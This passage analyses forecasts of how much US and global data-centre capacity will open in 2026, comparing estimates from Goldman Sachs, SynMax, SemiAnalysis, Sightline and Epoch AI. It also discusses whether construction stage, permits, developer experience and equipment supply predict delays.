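Forecasts of American openings in 2026 differ more in the number of projects they start with than in the share they expect to be late:

| Forecast | Starting total | Expected to open in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sightline's delay rate, applied to its US total | 12 GW | 6–8 GW |
| Goldman Sachs, May | 13.6 GW | 9 or 14 GW |
| SynMax, July | 21 GW | 14–16 GW |
| SemiAnalysis, as SynMax reports it | | 21 GW |

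Goldman Sachs has two entries because its article leaves unclear whether its 2026 forecast already allows for delays. It expects only about 60% of the capacity due in the next year to open on time. It says its figure of 11.5 GW for the last three quarters of 2026 allows for delays, but adding the 2.2 GW that opened in the first quarter gives 13.7 GW, about the same as the full schedule of 13.6 GW. If Goldman had not yet applied the 60%, the forecast for the year would be 2.2 + (0.6 × 11.5) = 9.1 GW.

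SynMax, which sells satellite monitoring of construction sites, argued that SemiAnalysis's forecast for 2026 was too high. SynMax's *2026 Won't Deliver 21 GW of Data Centers* starts from the 21 GW that both SemiAnalysis and SynMax's data partner, IIR, expected. It subtracts about 2 GW for projects where developers had not yet cleared the land, and another 3 to 5 GW for projects that would have to finish earlier than their median predicted dates to be ready in 2026.

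The first deduction is sensible, but the second removes too much. A project whose median date is in early 2027 might still have a 40% chance of opening by December. If all the projects in the second group had that chance, they would add 1 to 2 GW to the expected total, bringing it to 16–17 GW. A ceiling should count all of these projects in full, which gives 19 GW.

The 2.2 GW opened in the first quarter was a slow start for any of the higher forecasts. Reaching 14 GW would take an average of 3.9 GW in each remaining quarter, and reaching 21 GW would take 6.3 GW. Openings probably sped up in the second quarter, since Microsoft alone reported adding a gigawatt worldwide in that period.

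Epoch AI's tracker also uses satellite images and permits, and it offers a second check because Epoch AI doesn't depend on selling the data. The rough figure of 46 GW for all the world's AI data centres comes from the tracker's late-November count and assumes that the tracked sites still hold 44% of the total, as they did in September. The chips operating at the end of 2025 needed roughly 24 GW, and all the chips sold by then needed about 30 GW. On these figures, the world added 16 to 22 GW of AI capacity in eleven months. The tracker has gained sites since September, so its share may be higher. If it is 50%, the world added 11 to 17 GW.

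That range is too wide to show whether SynMax or SemiAnalysis was more accurate, especially as it covers the whole world and only AI. But nearly all of it lies above the 8 to 11 GW that Sightline's forecast implied for large data centres worldwide. Together with Goldman's figure for 2025, the range suggests that Sightline's list was much too short to be used as an upper limit. Full counts for 2026 will not be available until 2027, and the trackers will still differ over what to include. For example, Vincent (2026), in *CBRE*, reports 10.9 GW in the property firm's primary markets in mid-2026, while Goldman's figures imply about 45 GW in the whole country at the end of 2025.

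### Whether stage and experience predict delay

A project is more likely to open on time if its opening date is close. Goldman Sachs found that about 72% of American data centres due within four quarters had opened on time, and that the share falls for later dates. The on-time share may have been lower in 2025. Sightline found that 26% of the capacity expected that year slipped and that developers pushed back the opening dates of another 10% of projects, which puts the share on time below 74%.

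Physical progress is a better basis for a forecast than an announced date. SynMax treats land clearing as the first reliable sign of a real project, and says that projects already under construction are generally on schedule. Business Report's *The US data center boom isn't dying* reports that IIR expected about 37 GW to open in 2027, but that developers had not begun clearing land for about 20 GW of it by August 4, 2026. The median project takes 18 months from clearing to completion, so one that began that day would typically finish in February 2028. SynMax therefore expects only a little over 20 GW to open in 2027. This would be a poor upper limit, because some developers build much faster than the median.

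As well as tracking construction, SemiAnalysis checks whether the developer has secured land, a definite source of power and approved permits. It considers a project past the riskiest stage once at least two of these, and preferably all three, are in place. The New Mexico campus shows why permits matter. It had land and a plan for power but no approval for its turbines or pipeline, and its estimated delay is about two years. The parts of the New Jersey campus that were already under construction slipped by only a few months.

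Both sides of the dispute also think inexperienced builders are late more often. Sightline's Wang told Latitude Media that delays were worst among smaller and newer companies, and Knuhtsen and colleagues blame newcomers' optimism for the problems in New Jersey and Denton. Aurora Energy Research uses developers' track records to judge 277 GW of planned capacity, according to Data Center Richness. But cases chosen because they were late can't show how often newcomers succeed. xAI was a newcomer when it finished its first data centre in 122 days, and established companies have delays too. *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* (Martucci, 2026) reports that local opposition and shortages of workers and equipment threaten even projects backed by big technology companies.

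QTS, a large and established developer, has announced nearly 5 GW since January 2024. About a quarter of that was due by the end of 2025 but was still under construction in early 2026. Latitude Media reports that analysts can see these delays because QTS publishes the status of its projects, while Amazon, Meta and Stargate don't share their timelines. Comparing delay rates could therefore make the most open companies look the least reliable. To test whether experience matters, a researcher would have to follow every project that had reached the same stage by a given date, using images instead of company disclosures.

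Even an accurate delay rate for individual projects may not predict total capacity if equipment is scarce. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that several large makers of electrical equipment have sold their main products three to four years ahead, so when one buyer cancels, the next in line can take its place. Suppose transformer makers can supply 20 GW of data centres in 2028 and developers have ordered enough for 30 GW. If 5 GW of projects fail, the makers can still supply 20 GW to the rest. An estimator would then learn more about the limit on capacity by asking transformer makers, including the Chinese companies that American developers increasingly use, how much they can deliver than by working out which projects will fail.
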